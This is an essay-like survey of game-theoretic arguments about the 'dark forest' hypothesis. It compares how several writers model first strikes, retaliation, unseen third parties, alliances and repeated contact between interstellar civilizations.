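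A careful predator might also make its victim appear to have destroyed itself. Other observers would become suspicious only if too many neighbouring species seemed to destroy themselves within a short time. Astronomers who found the ruins of a dead civilization therefore could not be sure that it had destroyed itself, and if they relied on a record of such ruins, they might overestimate how dangerous civilizations are to themselves.

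Kent describes several kinds of quiet galaxy. One contains cautious predators and cautious species that stay at home. In another, a single stealthy predator dominates the rest. A third contains only species that are afraid of contact. Even a shy species might destroy a noisy neighbour for fear that the noise would attract something worse. If nine in ten predators and nine in ten harmless species keep quiet, a species' silence is no evidence of goodwill.

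### Korhonen's uncertain attackers

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, grants that civilizations may never be able to prove they are peaceful, and that they might fear one another because any fast starship is a weapon. By his figures, two tonnes travelling at half the speed of light would carry about as much energy as the world's nuclear stockpile. But he assumes that civilizations weigh risks against benefits, that technology has limits, and that nothing travels faster than light. Under these assumptions, no attack is certain to succeed, and an attacker has to worry about retaliation.

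An attacker's first problem is old information. Korhonen estimates that a million civilizations spread evenly through the Galaxy would be about 200 light-years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and even a strike at nearly the speed of light would take another 200 years to arrive. In those 400 years the target might have built hidden habitats or settled another star. The apparently weak target might also be a decoy that an advanced civilization set up to lure aggressors into the open.

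An attacker would also have to worry about survivors. Korhonen writes that five thousand people could grow back to seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1 per cent a year, but at that rate it would take about 1,400 years. Recovery in 700 years would require 2 per cent growth. Either is a short time for an attacker that wanted permanent safety. Any witnesses, including the attacker's own colonies, might also decide that the attacker was too dangerous to leave alone.

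Korhonen combines these problems in a formula. An attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every essential target, hits them all, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no other civilization able and willing to act against it. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, its chance of punishment is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185.

At 90 per cent each, the chance is 0.34. He compares this with human nuclear strategy, where the prospect of losing even 1 to 10 per cent of the population seems enough to deter a state.

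But an attacker must also consider the danger of waiting, which the formula leaves out. If we treat 18.5 per cent as the chance that a strike fails in the game, and retaliation means a loss of 10, attacking is still the better choice whenever p is above about 3.5 per cent. If the loss is 100, p must be above 24 per cent. So the fear of retaliation restrains a civilization that is only slightly afraid of its neighbour, but may not restrain one that expects an attack anyway.

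Distance strengthens Korhonen's case in another way. In the game, a successful first strike removes all the danger from the other side, but a real one cannot stop a strike already on its way. Suppose p is 50 per cent, retaliation causes a loss of 50, and half of the danger comes from weapons already in flight. Attacking then stops being worthwhile at a failure rate of roughly a third, down from 49 per cent.

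Korhonen's analysis does not cover accidents or attacks motivated by ideology. He thinks a civilization too advanced to fear us would have no reason to attack us. Kent responds to this kind of argument that conquest might be so easy for such a civilization that three bored undergraduates could do it with borrowed lab equipment. They would not need their government's approval, so we might not be safe even if the civilization as a whole were peaceful.

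### Unseen third parties

A two-player game has no equivalent of Korhonen's witnesses. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of the choice between attacking a neighbour, cooperating with it and doing neither. Ten assume that everyone knows who all the players are, which no real civilization could know.

In Dam's main example, a civilization has found a neighbour that it knows will attack in every later round. If no one else intervenes, the civilization can expect to last 2.63 rounds out of the present one and the next two if it strikes, and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might punish a strike, or help a civilization that had held back. Dam proves that if the civilization puts the chance of such intervention above 44.5 per cent, some beliefs about the third party would make doing nothing the better choice. With two hundred later rounds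 instead of two, the threshold drops to 3.9 per cent.

The beliefs that reverse the answer are worst cases, in which third parties respond in exactly the wrong way, and Dam does not argue that such parties are likely. But the theorem applies to every course, including cooperation. When nothing is assumed about unseen parties, the threshold is always below one half, unless the civilization knows that all its other options would destroy it. So no argument that considers only two civilizations can establish that survivors must have been aggressive, or that they must have been peaceful.

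A reckless strike can even save the civilization that launches it by accident. In another of Dam's examples, a strong enemy is about to attack a civilization that has done nothing. If the civilization had struck its neighbour, it would have revealed itself to a weak enemy, which would have attacked first and probably failed. The strong enemy would then have been less sure that anything was left to destroy, and would have used its only attack elsewhere. The civilization can expect to last 4.87 of seven rounds if it strikes and 1.97 if it does not, although it poses no threat to either enemy.

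A galaxy with many observers can also be deadly even if nearly all of them do nothing. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau 2026, as reported by Dam) analyses a volunteer's dilemma in which every observer wants a newly discovered planet destroyed but would rather someone else did it. If each observer gains v from the planet's destruction and loses c by striking, the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − c/v as the number of observers grows. With v = 100, c = 1 and a thousand observers, each strikes with a probability of only about 0.5 per cent, but the planet has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed. If we watched one of these observers ignore a hundred new planets in a row, we would therefore learn almost nothing about what it wanted.

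Jebari and Asker (2024) are more hopeful. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, they argue that if we found a civilization nearby, there would probably be many others we hadn't seen, and something must be preventing them from attacking us. If both sides reasoned this way, they could avoid the Hobbesian trap. But our radio signals have been travelling for only about a century, so a civilization 100 light-years away has had no time to respond to them. Life on Earth has survived much longer, but as in Lane's argument, this is evidence only against thorough exterminators nearby. Whatever restrains other civilizations might be fear or distance, and it might not last.

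### Borisenko's alliances

Borisenko is the most optimistic of these writers. He thinks that survival among dangerous neighbours favours benevolence, by the following steps.

1. Some hostile civilizations will always arise.
2. No civilization can survive them for long without a few cooperative neighbours.
3. So cooperative civilizations outlast hostile ones and come to dominate.
4. So hostile civilizations are rare anomalies.

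He credits the claim about collective defence (2) to Korhonen. But Korhonen thinks that allies could rarely arrive in time to fight off a surprise attack. An ally 30 light-years away would learn of the attack 30 years late, and its ships would need another 300 years at a tenth of the speed of light. Korhonen does expect peaceful civilizations to combine against an aggressor afterwards, and this might deter one. Suppose that a strike is certain to succeed and that p is 10 per cent. Attacking is then the better choice in the game, because the attacker loses 1 by striking but avoids an expected loss of 10. If the victim has three allies, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of tracing the attacker and destroying it, the attacker faces an extra expected loss of about 14, and not attacking becomes the better choice.

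Cooperation requires allies, though, and Borisenko's argument that they exist is circular. He expects civilizations to be close together because they keep settling nearby planets, partly to shorten their communication links, until between 1 and 99 per cent of habitable planets are occupied. In his account, the neighbours that make a cooperative culture succeed are there because that culture has already filled the Galaxy with them. If civilizations start out 200 light-years apart, as Korhonen estimates, a lone cooperative civilization may have no one to cooperate with.

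The allies must also be willing to fight, but each would prefer the others to take the risk, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. If each ally gains 60 when an aggressor is removed and loses 50 by fighting it, the chance that anyone in a large alliance fights is only about 17 per cent. A treaty could solve this problem if members kept their promises, but Borisenko's network relies on honest messages that members cannot physically verify. His argument that such a network needs honesty to work explains why members would want honesty, but not how they would get it.

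Repeated dealings could help two parties keep the peace if each would answer any attack with permanent hostility, and Ou gives a condition for this to work. Suppose that each gets 3 per round from peace, 4 from exploiting a peaceful partner and 1 from mutual hostility. Peace holds if the next round matters at least a third as much as the present one. If a round lasts as long as a message takes to go there and back, neighbours 30 light-years apart could discount the future by up to about 1.8 per cent a year and still keep the peace. At 200 light-years, the limit is about 0.27 per cent. Borisenko's close neighbours could therefore keep the peace with much less patience than Korhonen's distant ones. But the threat of retaliation only deters attacks that leave the victim able to respond, such as raids or broken agreements, and not extermination.

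Even if the alliances exist and work, their members need not be benevolent to outsiders. Athens destroyed Melos while leading a league that Greek cities had formed to defend themselves against Persia. Borisenko's network would destroy self-replicating probes, which he classes as hostile competitors. He also considers a young civilization a dangerous anomaly if it wrongly thinks it is alone and starts expanding carelessly. Humans could make that mistake without wishing anyone harm.

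Borisenko assumes nearby, trustworthy allies who are ready to fight. He could derive from this that unprovoked attacks on members of the alliance would be rare, but he does not derive benevolence from survival.

### Four reasons for leaving others alone

The disagreements among the four positions come largely from different guesses about the setting.

| Position | Detection | First strikes | Travel time | Repeated contact |
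|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark forest | Broadcasters attract attack, while attackers stay hidden | Usually succeed | Too long to build trust | Almost none |
| Kent | Others find mainly conspicuous species | Often succeed, but may expose the attacker | Distance keeps quiet planets hidden | Too rare to rely on |
| Korhonen | Attackers miss targets, and witnesses may notice | Rarely certain to succeed | Gives targets centuries to grow | Mostly retaliation |
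| Borisenko | Allies can identify aggressors | Bring collective punishment | Short between close neighbours | Regular |

In all four settings, an old civilization might never have attacked anyone, for any of four reasons. It might have goodwill and refuse to harm strangers even when it could do so safely. It might fear retaliation, or third parties it cannot see. It might be indifferent, with nothing to gain from an attack. Or it might be unable to reach anyone.

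Humans have left others alone for all of these reasons. Spain and the Aztecs had never fought before 1492 because neither knew the other existed. Within thirty years of Columbus's first voyage, a Spanish army had destroyed the Aztec capital. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war largely out of fear. Most people do not set out to harm the ants in a field, but will destroy their nest to build a house. The closest of these cases to goodwill is India's ban on outsiders landing on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have bows and spears and could not resist the Indian navy.

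To tell the reasons apart, we would need to know what the civilization did when it could have attacked. If we begin by thinking the four reasons equally likely, and each would have produced the same long record of leaving others alone, the record leaves the probability of goodwill at 25 per cent. If we learn that the civilization could have reached its neighbours all along, that probability rises to a third. If it also spared a neighbour too weak to retaliate, when sure that nobody else was watching, the probability rises to a half. We could rule out indifference as well only if that neighbour's planet held something the civilization badly wanted.
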